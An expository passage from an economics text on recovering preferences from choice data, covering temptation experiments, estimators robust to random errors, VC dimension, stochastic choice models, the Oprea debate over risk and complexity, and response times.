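In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) tested whether people would pay to avoid a temptation they expected to resist. Her 120 subjects at New York University each wrote down a strange event from their lives, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The subjects then did a tedious task in which they watched a number that changed every second and had to enter it at each of five prompts, earning 2 dollars per correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task lost the payment for one of the prompts.

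Before the task, the subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, the story for certain, and the chance to decide during the task. With probability one half, each subject received the menu with the choice regardless of her ranking. Otherwise, she was more likely to receive a menu the higher she had ranked it. Toussaert could therefore observe what subjects did when given a choice they had wanted to avoid.

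Forty-three subjects (36 per cent) ranked no access first, the choice second and the story last, which is how the diner who resists the burger ranks her menus. Random rankings would produce this order only 8 per cent of the time. On a more conservative count, 23 per cent of subjects were of this type. Only 2.5 per cent ranked the menus like someone who is certain to give in.

The ranking alone doesn't prove that self-control is costly. Suppose a diner feels no cost of self-control but expects to give in to the burger half the time. She values the menu with both dishes at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the same as the diner who always resists at a cost of 1. Toussaert therefore asked subjects what they expected to do. Almost all of those with the self-control ranking expected to resist. Among those given the choice, only one subject with this ranking read the story, compared with more than 20 per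 cent of the other subjects.

Someone with no interest in the story wouldn't read it either. She would be indifferent between having no access to it and having the choice, and might rank no access first only because she had to rank the menus somehow. Subjects could report ties, but the payment rule gave them no strict incentive to do so. Toussaert therefore asked how much money they would pay (from 1 to 50 cents), or how many extra minutes of the task they would do, to get a menu they had ranked higher. Such checks matter because people who hardly care about commitment may still choose it when it is free. Toussaert cites an experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues in which 59 per cent of subjects chose commitment when it was free, but almost none did when it cost 25 cents.

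In Toussaert's full sample, subjects performed worse on the task when they could choose to read the story, which suggests that resisting took some effort. If so, policies that remove temptations may help more people than behaviour indicates. A smoking ban, for example, could benefit former smokers who never relapse but find it hard to abstain.

*Information and Temptation* (2023) applies the same idea to facts that people might prefer not to know. Participants decided whether to claim a bonus payment, and could later find out whether their decision had reduced a donation to charity. They couldn't use this information for any further decision, so a wish to see or avoid it couldn't reflect a preference about what to do next. Almost half of the participants had strict preferences between menus.

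People don't always foresee their own temptations. The people Toussaert classified as self-control types predicted their behaviour almost perfectly, but Le Yaouanq used menu choices to measure naivety about temptation and found that partial naivety was common. A naive diner would pay too little to keep the burger off the menu, so an analyst who looked only at her menu choices would underestimate how much the burger tempts her.

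### Experiments on flexibility

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested whether people want flexibility because they are unsure of their future preferences. Subjects chose between menus of contracts for a task that required real effort, then chose how much to work under those contracts. Forty-eight per cent of subjects strictly preferred flexibility. Toussaert notes that the experiment found no evidence of a preference for commitment. Her own results may differ because the stranger's secret in her experiment was probably more tempting than a work contract.

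Dean and McNeill also found that subjects who would pay to have an option included were more likely to use it, as Ahn and Sarver's model predicts. When Dean and McNeill added a random element to the contracts, more subjects preferred flexibility. Because the experimenters changed the uncertainty themselves, this supports the idea that uncertainty caused the preference.

Some apparent preference for flexibility could come from careless answers. Huynh (2020) calculated the most apparent preference for flexibility that random choice could produce and compared it with menu choices in a laboratory experiment. The subjects showed more preference for flexibility than random choice could explain.

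## Recovery from choices with random errors

Ruth can answer carelessly in any domain, not just when choosing between menus. If she misreads a single question, there may be no admissible preference that fits all her answers, even though her true preference is admissible. The recovery theorem then doesn't apply, because it needs an estimate that fits every answer. Chambers and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that allows for mistakes.

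In this version, the analyst draws two options at random, independently of each other and of all earlier draws, and offers them to Ruth. If Ruth strictly prefers one, she picks it with a probability above one half, so the model excludes pairs from which she usually picks the worse option. The probability can differ from pair to pair. She might pick the better lottery 99 per cent of the time when it is obviously better, but only 51 per cent of the time when both are complicated and almost equally good.

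### Counting contradictions

The analyst now looks for the admissible preference that contradicts the smallest share of Ruth's choices. Chambers and colleagues call this the Kemeny-minimizing estimator, because the Kemeny distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently.

Suppose Ruth's utilities for schools A, B and C are again 1, 0.62 and 0, and the analyst considers only two possible utilities for B, 0.62 and 0.40. The table lists each lottery's percentage chances of A, B and C.

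| Pair | First lottery | Second lottery | Better if B is 0.62 | Better if B is 0.40 | Ruth's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 20, 20 | 30, 40, 30 | first | first | first |
| 2 | 10, 80, 10 | 45, 10, 45 | first | second | first |
| 3 | 30, 30, 40 | 20, 70, 10 | second | second | second |
| 4 | 50, 20, 30 | 25, 70, 5 | second | first | second |
| 5 | 70, 10, 20 | 55, 15, 30 | first | first | first |
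| 6 | 5, 55, 40 | 15, 25, 60 | first | first | second |
| 7 | 20, 65, 15 | 40, 25, 35 | first | second | first |
| 8 | 35, 5, 60 | 10, 50, 40 | second | first | first |
| 9 | 80, 10, 10 | 60, 25, 15 | first | first | first |
| 10 | 15, 45, 40 | 25, 60, 15 | second | second | second |

Ruth made mistakes on pairs 6 and 8. A utility of 0.62 contradicts those two choices, and a utility of 0.40 contradicts four (pairs 2, 4, 6 and 7), so the analyst correctly picks 0.62.

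Only pairs 2, 4, 7 and 8 affect the result, because the two candidates agree about the rest. If Ruth has an independent 40 per cent chance of erring on each disputed pair, the wrong candidate wins outright about 18 per cent of the time with four disputed pairs, about 7 per cent with 40, and less than 0.01 per cent with 400.

If the analyst allowed any utility for B between 0 and 1, she would choose a value between 0.50 and 0.56, which contradicts only pair 6. The larger class lets her fit Ruth's mistake on pair 8, which makes her estimate worse. This is overfitting, where an analyst treats errors in the data as part of the preference.

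### Why the estimates converge

The consistency theorem requires the earlier assumptions about the domain and the class of preferences. It also requires that the random draws can produce options in every part of the domain and that they produce ties with probability zero. If Ruth's preference belongs to the class, the probability that the estimate falls within any given margin of error approaches one as the number of her answers grows.

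The proof compares how often each preference would match Ruth's choices in the long run. If an admissible preference differs from hers, local strictness and continuity imply that the two rank some region of pairs in opposite strict orders. The analyst draws pairs from that region with positive probability, and Ruth follows her own preference there more than half the time. Her true preference therefore has the highest long-run share of matches.

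The analyst sees only a finite sample, in which a wrong preference might match more choices than the true one by luck. Because the class is compact, the sample shares approach the long-run shares for all its members at once, so no wrong preference outside the margin can keep matching more choices than the true one as the sample grows. Chambers and colleagues need the class to be closed for this step. In the curry kitchen example, a class that allowed enough peaks and troughs would contain a preference that fits all of Ruth's answers, including her mistakes.

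The analyst doesn't need to model the errors, because the estimator only counts contradictions. Economists who study discrete choice usually assume that errors add a random amount to each utility and don't depend on the pair. Here, Ruth could make more errors in choices about schools than in choices about money, and the analyst wouldn't have to know. But the analyst gives up what she could learn about the strength of Ruth's preferences from how often Ruth picks each option.

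Random errors also make it harder for the analyst to detect that she has assumed the wrong class of preferences. If Ruth never made errors, an answer that fit no admissible preference would prove that the class is wrong. When she can make errors, even the best estimate usually contradicts some of her answers, and the analyst can't tell from this alone whether Ruth made mistakes or has a preference outside the class. Chambers and colleagues mention a method that Halevy, Persitz and Zrill published in 2018 for purchases from budgets, which separates the misfit due to inconsistent choices from the misfit due to a wrong formula.

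### Why ties must have probability zero

The model doesn't restrict what Ruth does when she is indifferent. If the analyst often offers her ties and she usually breaks them in the same direction, her choices can look like a strict preference.

Suppose the analyst uses only lotteries whose chances are multiples of 5 per cent, as in the table. A girl whose utility for B is exactly 0.5 is indifferent between chances of 30, 40 and 30 per cent and chances of 40, 20 and 40. If she always breaks such ties by choosing the lottery with the higher chance of B, she chooses exactly like someone whose utility for B is 0.501, so the analyst cannot tell the two apart, however many questions about these lotteries they answer.

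The problem disappears if the analyst draws lotteries uniformly at random from the whole triangle. The lotteries that are exactly as good as a given one form a line, which has no area, so the probability of drawing one is zero. The analyst also never draws the same pair twice, so it doesn't matter whether Ruth would repeat her mistake.

### Theories that can fit anything

An analyst overfits more easily when the class of preferences has a higher VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that Chase and Prasad calculated for discounting. A class that can fit every pattern of answers to a set of questions can fit the answers even when some of them are mistakes.

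The class of preferences in which each customer has a favourite strength of curry, and dislikes too much chilli exactly as much as too little, has VC dimension 1. A choice between two curries shows only whether the customer's favourite is above or below the midpoint of the pair, and a favourite can't be both below the lower of two midpoints and above the higher one.

If we let a customer's liking fall at any rate on either side of his favourite, the VC dimension becomes infinite. Consider customers whose favourite strength is 0.5, and the pairs 0.4 and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, and so on. Some of these customers prefer both strengths in each pair to both strengths in the next. They can still rank the two strengths within each pair either way, so any pattern of answers across the pairs is possible.

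Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, motivate the measure with a theorist who wants to publish evidence for her theory and an editor who doesn't trust her. She could design a questionnaire that her theory passes whatever the subject answers. The editor can rule this out by insisting on more questions than the theory's VC dimension. (They use preferences with a single peak as an example of a finite dimension, but the nested pairs of curries are a counterexample.)

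Their main results concern bets on events with unknown probabilities. They study expected utility, the multiple-prior model and Choquet expected utility, in which a person gives every event a weight, and the weight of two disjoint events combined needn't equal the sum of their separate weights. The table gives the VC dimensions for different numbers of states of the world.

| Theory | 2 states | 10 states | 20 states |
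|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | at least 2 | at least 252 | at least 184,756 |
| Multiple priors | 2 | infinite | infinite |

The Choquet model is so flexible because it gives each event its own weight, and ten states can be combined into 1,024 events. Its dimension for ten states is at most 1,025. The multiple-prior model has an infinite dimension even with three states, because a set of probabilities can have any number of corners. If the analyst limits the number of corners, the dimension becomes finite. All these values assume that the analyst knows the utility of each payoff, and they would be higher if she also had to estimate a utility function.

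Basu and Echenique conclude that an analyst can't learn multiple-prior preferences with three or more states, however many choices she sees. The consistency theorem still applies to these preferences when payoffs are in units of utility, since it doesn't require a finite VC dimension. The two results are compatible because they use different standards. Basu and Echenique require one sample size that is large enough for every random process that might generate the questions, including processes that concentrate on the pairs where the theory is most flexible. The consistency theorem shows that the estimates converge when the process is held fixed.

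### A bound on the number of answers

If the VC dimension is finite, Chambers and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of answers the analyst needs. In the long run, Ruth's true preference agrees with a larger share of her choices than any preference at least a distance η away does. Let r be the smallest such difference in shares. The number of answers needed to guarantee an error below η is then at most proportional to 1/r².

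For expected utility, they measure distance between the normalized lists of utilities. On this scale, the preferences with utilities of 0.62 and 0.40 for B are about 0.25 apart. They assume that the analyst draws lotteries evenly, and that Ruth picks the better one with probability at least

1/2 + C·|difference in expected utility|ᵏ,

where C is a positive constant. If k = 0, she does better than a coin toss by at least the same margin on every pair. If k = 1, the margin can shrink in proportion to the difference between the lotteries. With d prizes, the number of answers is at most proportional to

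(1/η)^(8(d − 1) + 4k) · ln(1/δ),

where δ is now the probability that the estimate misses the target.

With three schools and k = 0, the exponent is 16, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. With k = 1, the exponent is 20, and halving the error multiplies the bound by more than a million.

These are upper bounds, and they don't predict how many answers an analyst will need. The proof finds the lead r by counting disagreements only in two tiny regions of the triangle, each with a radius of about 0.002 when η = 0.25. The constants are also large, and the explicit formula for three prizes gives more than 280,000 answers even for a very rough estimate.

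A direct calculation, which isn't in their paper, gives a much better result for three schools. Suppose A is the best school and C the worst, with utilities of 1 and 0. Two preferences that give B utilities v and w then disagree on a share |v − w|/3 of the pairs the analyst might draw. For 0.62 and 0.40, that is about 7 per cent. Halving the gap between v and w halves this share. If Ruth's error rate is the same on every pair, halving the gap also halves the lead r, so the general bound of 1/r² grows only fourfold.

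In the preprint they circulated in November 2020, Chambers and colleagues also say that the bound for expected utility can be rewritten as an error that shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of answers. Simply inverting the bound doesn't give this rate. With d = 3 and k = 0, it gives n^(−1/16), which is far slower than n^(−1/3). The faster rate may still be correct, since the direct calculation gives n^(−1/2) in this case, but it needs a separate argument.

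### Rates for utilities

Chambers and colleagues (2023) bound the error in an estimated utility function. They measure the utility of a bundle by finding the quantity x for which a person would be equally happy with the bundle or with x units of every good. For payment plans, x is a constant payment at every date. Suppose Ruth has linear utility and a discount factor of 0.9. She would value 110 dollars now and nothing next year at about 57.89 dollars, because she would be equally happy with 57.89 dollars now and the same amount next year.

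The analyst again chooses the utility function that fits the most choices. If all admissible utility functions obey the same Lipschitz bound and the VC dimension is finite, the error is at most proportional to n^(−1/(2d)) for d goods or dates. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many choices with two dates, and 1,024 times as many with five.

For homothetic preferences, the exponent is −1/(4d), so halving the bound with two goods takes 256 times as many answers. An analyst needs only one indifference curve to know a homothetic preference, and Chambers and colleagues don't impose a common Lipschitz bound on these preferences for this result, so we can't infer from the exponent that they are harder to learn.

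Both rates require Ruth to pick the better option with a probability at least some fixed margin above one half, however similar the options are. This assumption is much stronger than the one in the 2021 consistency theorem. It fails if Ruth's choices approach coin tosses as two plans become equally good, which seems likely for most people.

### Choosing the next question

Random questions are inefficient. If the analyst has narrowed the utility of B to either 0.62 or 0.40, about 93 of every 100 random pairs can't help her decide between the two values. She would do better to choose each question based on the earlier answers.

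Payró and Piermont give a formula for the value of a question. Each possible answer corresponds to the set W of utility functions that would produce it. Let μ(W) be the analyst's prior probability that Ruth's utility is in W, and let τ(W) be the value to the analyst of learning that it is. The question is worth the sum of μ(W)·τ(W) over the possible answers.

The analyst chooses the function τ according to what she wants to know. If she only wants to find out whether Ruth is risk-averse, she can set τ to 1 for answers that settle this and 0 for all others. If she wants to reduce her overall uncertainty, she can set τ(W) = −log μ(W), which makes the value of a question the expected reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, a question whose two answers are equally likely is worth 1 bit, and one whose answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is worth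 0.47 bits. Payró and Piermont note that Drake and colleagues proposed a procedure in 2022 that uses this measure to choose questions one after another.

The formula and the search that halves the interval for the utility of B at each step both assume that Ruth makes no mistakes. A single error can make the search permanently exclude the true utility. If Ruth wrongly takes the lottery when it offers a 0.5 chance of A, the analyst concludes that the utility of B is below 0.5 and never looks above 0.5 again. If Ruth errs on 10 per cent of questions, she answers ten in a row correctly only about 35 per cent of the time.

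The analyst can protect herself against errors by adjusting the probability of each possible value of B's utility instead of ruling any out. After each answer, she multiplies a value's probability by 0.9 if the value fits the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The most informative next question sets the chance of A at the median, so that the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. Here is what happens if she starts with all values equally likely and Ruth gets the first question wrong.

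| Question | Chance of A in the lottery | Ruth's pick | Probability that B is worth more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | the lottery (a mistake) | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.28 | B | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.40 | B | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.47 | B | 0.58 |

After three correct answers, the analyst again thinks it more likely than not that B is worth more than 0.5, and her next question uses a chance of 0.57. With a 10 per cent error rate, each answer provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. Nineteen questions therefore reduce the analyst's uncertainty about as much as ten would if Ruth never made mistakes.

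Unlike the Kemeny estimator, this method requires the analyst to know how often Ruth errs. An analyst who assumes 10 per cent when the true rate is 30 per cent will become confident too quickly. The search also moves towards lotteries that Ruth finds almost exactly as good as B, and she is probably most likely to make mistakes on these. If her picks there are close to coin tosses, each answer gives far less than 0.53 bits, and the analyst may learn more from lotteries a little further from the median. The analyst also cannot rely on the consistency theorem, because each question depends on Ruth's earlier answers and so the pairs are not independent draws.

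## Choice frequencies, mixed populations and systematic mistakes

An analyst who uses the Kemeny estimator learns which of two options Ruth prefers, but not by how much. If Ruth picks fish over steak 95 times in 100 and fish over pasta only 55 times, it's natural to think she likes fish much better than steak and only slightly better than pasta. To estimate the size of these differences, the analyst needs a model of how Ruth's errors depend on her utilities.

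### From shares to strengths

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the best-known model of this kind in 1952. The probability that Ruth picks x over y is

P(x, y) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)]).

The choice shares depend only on the utility gap between the two options. A gap of 0 gives a share of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Economists call this the logit model, and often multiply all the utilities by a precision parameter λ. Doubling λ and halving every utility leaves the shares unchanged, so we can't tell from the shares whether Ruth has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or weak preferences and chooses carefully.

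The analyst also has to know the link, the curve that turns utility gaps into choice shares. Suppose Ruth picks a over b 73 per cent of the time and b over c 88 per cent of the time. The second gap is about twice the first with a logistic link, 1.9 times with a link based on the normal distribution, and 1.7 times with a straight line. If the analyst knows only that the share rises with the gap, she can conclude only that the second gap is larger.

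When Ruth chooses between a and c, the straight line predicts that she always picks a, so a single pick of c would refute it. The logistic link predicts a share of 95.3 per cent for a and the normal link 96.4 per cent, so telling these two apart reliably would take more than a thousand choices.

With a richer set of options, the analyst doesn't have to know the link beforehand. Gérard Debreu gave the condition in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). For any four options,

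if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).

If shares depend only on utility gaps, both inequalities mean that u(a) + u(d) ≥ u(b) + u(c), so the condition must hold. Debreu proved the converse for domains in which every share between two observed ones also occurs. On these domains, the condition guarantees a utility function, unique up to its zero point and unit, for which a larger share always means a larger gap. The analyst can look for a series of sums of money in which Ruth picks each over the one before it 73 per cent of the time. These sums are equally spaced in utility, like those from the trade-off method. Three schools are too few options for this, so in that case the link between shares and utility gaps remains an assumption.

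Debreu's condition can easily fail. Suppose Ruth picks a fish dinner over a steak dinner 50 per cent of the time, and the fish plus a dollar over the steak 51 per cent of the time. Under the condition, the even split means that fish and steak have equal utility, so she should also pick the fish plus a dollar over the fish alone 51 per cent of the time. But she would always take the dollar, because that comparison is too easy to get wrong, even though the difference in utility is tiny.

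### Cautious people who seem to gamble

Logit estimates of risk aversion have a further problem. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2018, consider a choice between 5 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar otherwise. They use a standard family of utility functions,

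u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1 − ω),

with the logarithm of m when ω = 1. A higher ω means more risk aversion. Someone with ω below about 0.19 prefers the gamble, and everybody else prefers the 5 dollars. The more risk-averse Ruth is, the more often she should take the safe option, but the logit model with λ = 1 doesn't predict this.

| Risk aversion ω | Share choosing 5 dollars, noise in utility | Share choosing 5 dollars, noise in ω |
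|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 90% |
| 1.15 | 75% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | over 99% |
| 5 | 56% | almost 100% |

In the middle column, the share peaks at ω = 0.75 and then falls. If Ruth takes the 5 dollars 75 per cent of the time, the analyst can't tell whether her ω is 0.5 or 1.15. The share falls because a higher ω shrinks the utilities of all these sums towards zero while the noise stays the same size. At ω = 5, the expected utilities of the two options differ by only 0.22, so the model predicts that an extremely cautious person will choose almost at random.

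Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens with any independent noise added to the utilities, for every pair of gambles whose ranking depends on a person's risk aversion. As the payoffs grow, the peak moves towards the level of ω at which the two options tie. An analyst with data on large payoffs may then be unable to estimate an ω above that level for a very cautious person.

The problem comes partly from the unit of utility. If the analyst sets the utility of 1 dollar to 0 and that of 60 dollars to 1 for everyone, the gap between the safe sum and the gamble becomes u(5) − 0.1, which rises steadily with ω. Nathaniel Wilcox proposed a model along these lines, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it doesn't solve the problem for gambles with more than three possible outcomes.

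Their own remedy is to put the noise in the preference parameter. Each time Ruth chooses, her risk aversion is ω plus a random amount, and she takes the 5 dollars whenever the total exceeds 0.19. With logistic noise, the share is

1 / (1 + e^−λ(ω − 0.19)),

which always rises with ω. The last column of the table uses λ = 4.

When fitted to choices by 253 subjects from an earlier experiment, the model with noise in utility gave an average ω of 0.66, and the model with noise in the parameter gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively. The same anomaly can affect discount rates, but mostly when payments are far in the future. In this experiment, the two estimates of the annual discount rate were almost identical, at 0.27 and 0.26.

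With this remedy, the model predicts that Ruth never picks a lottery that is worse than the alternative at every level of risk aversion. People sometimes do, so the analyst has to add a separate probability of choosing by mistake.

### Populations that look like a coin toss

Analysts often calculate choice shares from many people who each answer once. If 73 per cent of them pick fish over steak, perhaps everybody likes fish a little better and chooses with some error. Or 73 per cent may always want fish and the rest always want steak, in which case the share measures how common the taste for fish is, not how strong it is.

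Pooling choices can also hide people's tastes. Suppose half the diners in one town rank three dishes a, b, c from best to worst, and the other half rank them c, b, a. In a second town, half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b. In a third, everybody chooses at random. In all three towns, diners choose each dish over each of the others half the time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the three dishes equal utility.

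The difference matters if a canteen can serve only one dish. In the first town, b is a sensible compromise because it is everyone's second choice, while a is the least favourite of half the diners. In the second town, a is the compromise.

The analyst can tell the towns apart by asking each diner two questions, first "a or b?" and then "b or c?", and recording each diner's answers as a pair. The table shows the percentage of diners who give each pair of answers.

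| Town | a, then b | a, then c | b, then b | b, then c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Second | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Third | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Letting people choose from all three dishes at once would also tell the towns apart, because nobody in the first would pick b and nobody in the second would pick a. With four dishes, even seeing the choice shares from every possible menu may not be enough. A town split evenly between the rankings a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c produces the same shares from every menu as a town split evenly between a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d. The analyst again needs to know which answers came from the same person.

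Pooled choices can also suggest a preference that nobody has. If a third of the diners rank the dishes a, b, c, a third b, c, a, and a third c, a, b, then two thirds pick a over b, two thirds pick b over c, and two thirds pick c over a. Every diner's preferences are transitive, but an analyst who treats the pooled answers as those of one careless person will find a cycle. The consistency theorem for noisy choices doesn't apply here, because it assumes that all the answers come from a single preference.

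People may also choose differently because they know different things. Gualdani and Sinha (2023), in *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, treat observed choice shares as a mixture over people with different private information that the analyst doesn't see. They show that choice data alone put no restriction on preferences in this setting. The analyst has to restrict utilities and prior beliefs or use observable differences between people, and even then she usually gets only a range of possible preferences.

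When they applied their method to the 2017 British general election, the data no longer clearly supported several conclusions about voters' preferences that follow from assuming all voters are fully informed. Their simulations suggest that full information would have substantially reduced abstention and moved votes from the Conservatives and Labour to smaller parties.

### When the recovered preference is a mistake

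So far Ruth's errors have been random, and she has picked the better option more than half the time. If she consistently picks the worse option from certain pairs, more data will make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion about her preferences.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, which describe what someone chooses, from mental preferences, which reflect her well-being. They imagine a man whose happiness we could measure, but who chooses as if to minimize it, perhaps because he follows a faulty rule of thumb. His choices are consistent, so they pass every test of rationality, but the preference an analyst infers from them ranks his options in the reverse order of how happy they would make him.

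In a milder example, someone receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the top one without reading either. An observer would wrongly conclude that he prefers that candidate. Rubinstein and Salant argue that analysts should record the options, the choice and other details, such as the order in which the options appear. Reversing the order of the files would reveal this person's mistake, but it wouldn't reveal the mistake of someone who chooses whatever makes him least happy.

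Choices between lotteries may contain systematic mistakes of this sort. The weighting curves in the section on lotteries describe people who overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. These people also pay too much to avoid a small chance of a loss and too little to avoid a large one. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern, and it is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. The theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

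Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns arise without risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 might contain $25 each and 10 might be empty. In the lottery version, a subject received the contents of one random box. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, she received the average of all the boxes, in this case $22.50 for certain. Subjects chose between the boxes and a sure sum that rose in one-dollar steps, and the point where they switched gave their valuation. A subject who values this mirror at $18 is making a mistake, whatever her attitude to risk.

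In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued both versions. The fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. Subjects who showed these patterns more strongly with mirrors also tended to show them more strongly with lotteries (correlation 0.62). Oprea classified 82 per cent of subjects as showing the patterns without risk, and 14 per cent as showing them only with risk. He concluded that much of the behaviour comes from the difficulty of valuing lotteries rather than from a taste for or against risk.

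A sample of 113 students, given five times the incentives, showed a weaker fourfold pattern in both the lotteries and the mirrors. The pattern was 82 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong.

### Were the subjects confused?

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and colleagues (2025) objected that many subjects hadn't understood the task. Three quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median subject valued mirrors at their true worth and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

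On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn added that 21 per cent of subjects gave incoherent valuations, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. An example is valuing a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars more highly than a 90 per cent chance. He also explained how careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a number at random between 0 and 25 dollars will usually overvalue a mirror worth 2.50 and undervalue one worth 22.50. A person who is careless with mirrors is probably careless with lotteries too, which could produce the correlation between them.

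In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the comprehension questions were meant to teach subjects, who improved as they went along. Even among those who made no errors, average valuations of mirrors deviated significantly from their true worth in the predicted direction, and about three quarters of all deviations were in that direction. Valuations of mirrors and lotteries also remained correlated.

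The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it appears. If careless answers are spread evenly from 0 to 25 dollars, 90 per cent of them are too high for a mirror worth 2.50, and 75 per cent are too high for one worth 6.25. The same percentages are too low for mirrors worth 22.50 and 18.75. If all the errors came from carelessness, about 82 per cent would therefore be in the direction prospect theory predicts, a larger share than Oprea found.

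Simple pairwise choices avoid this bias, because random answers pull the share choosing each option towards one half rather than pulling valuations towards the middle of a price scale. The results so far conflict. Simonsohn reports that George Wu, one of his co-authors, found large differences between lotteries and mirrors in such choices. Oprea's 2024 paper cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices over the two were nearly identical.

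In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky themselves called the departures from expected utility normatively unacceptable, and derived them from general principles of perception that also apply without risk. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, a short response to Simonsohn, Oprea says that his paper doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour.

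Whether Ruth's weighting curve is a taste or a mistake matters little to an analyst who only wants to predict her choices, but a great deal to one who wants to choose on her behalf. Suppose Ruth values a 90 per cent chance of 25 dollars at 18 dollars, and the analyst is offered 19 dollars for the lottery. The analyst should sell if she dislikes the risk, but should probably keep the lottery if she has misjudged what 90 boxes out of 100 are worth. Wakker notes that he and two colleagues used prospect theory in 2001 to remove such distortions from people's answers and estimate the tastes behind them.

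### Values and irrationality

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can never separate a person's values from her mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains what she values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour. The analyst observes only the result, p(R). Many pairs give the same result. If Ruth always picks the hotter curry, here are three explanations:

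- She likes hot curry and picks what she likes best.
- She likes mild curry and picks what she likes least.
- She doesn't care about strength and follows a fixed habit of taking the hotter one.

The analyst can construct such alternatives for any behaviour, however complicated, and more questions don't help because each explanation already predicts every answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject the odd explanations for being more complicated, if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program. The habit explanation may even be simpler than the true one, since it just lists what Ruth does and leaves out why.

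The proof's premises are more open to dispute than its reasoning. The first premise is that any planner is possible. An analyst who assumes that Ruth usually picks the better option can rule out the second explanation at once. Economists routinely make such assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't object. Their point is that the analyst can't learn such an assumption from behaviour, so she has to supply it herself. Studying more people doesn't remove the need for it, because everybody could be picking what they like least.

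The second premise is that explanations are more plausible when they can be written as shorter programs. We have other good reasons to think that people don't systematically pick what they hate. Our own experience suggests they don't, and an animal that did would probably die. But these reasons also come from outside the choice data. Asking Ruth what she likes has the same limitation, because her answer is more behaviour, and the analyst must assume that it is roughly honest.

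If the analyst assumes that Ruth prefers more money to less, then Ruth makes a mistake when she values a mirror worth 22.50 dollars at 18, and the analyst can learn something about her planner from the size of the mistake. If the analyst also assumes that Ruth handles lotteries in the same way, the analyst can correct Ruth's lottery choices for that mistake. Few people would question the first assumption, but Oprea and his critics disagree about the second.

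### Response times

How long Ruth takes to choose can give information about her preferences that her choices alone do not. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close in value. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use this pattern in *Time Will Tell* (2021) to infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming a link function or a particular distribution of noise.

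Without such an assumption, even a clear majority of picks may mislead. Suppose Ruth's utility from x is 1 higher than her utility from y on 60 days out of 100, and 2 lower on the other 40. She picks x 60 per cent of the time, but y is better by 0.2 on average. If she takes four seconds to choose when the gap is 1 and two seconds when it is 2, all her quick picks are of y, which gives the analyst a warning.

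Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has the higher average utility if, for every time limit t, Ruth picks x within t at least as often as she picks y within t. The reasoning is short. Let v be the utility of x minus that of y on a given day. Picks within t are those where v is at least some size k in one direction or the other, so the condition says that

P(v ≥ k) ≥ P(v ≤ −k) for every k > 0.

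The average of v is the integral over all k of the left side minus the right side, so it can't be negative if the condition holds. In the example, the condition fails at three seconds, when Ruth has picked y 40 times and never x. If the gaps were +2 on 60 days and −1 on 40, the condition would hold.

Response times could also distinguish the three towns. Each diner should choose fastest between the dishes at the top and bottom of her ranking, because she values those two most differently. The quickest comparison on average should therefore be a against c in the first town and b against c in the second. If the third town's diners choose at random because they are nearly indifferent, they should be slow on all three comparisons.

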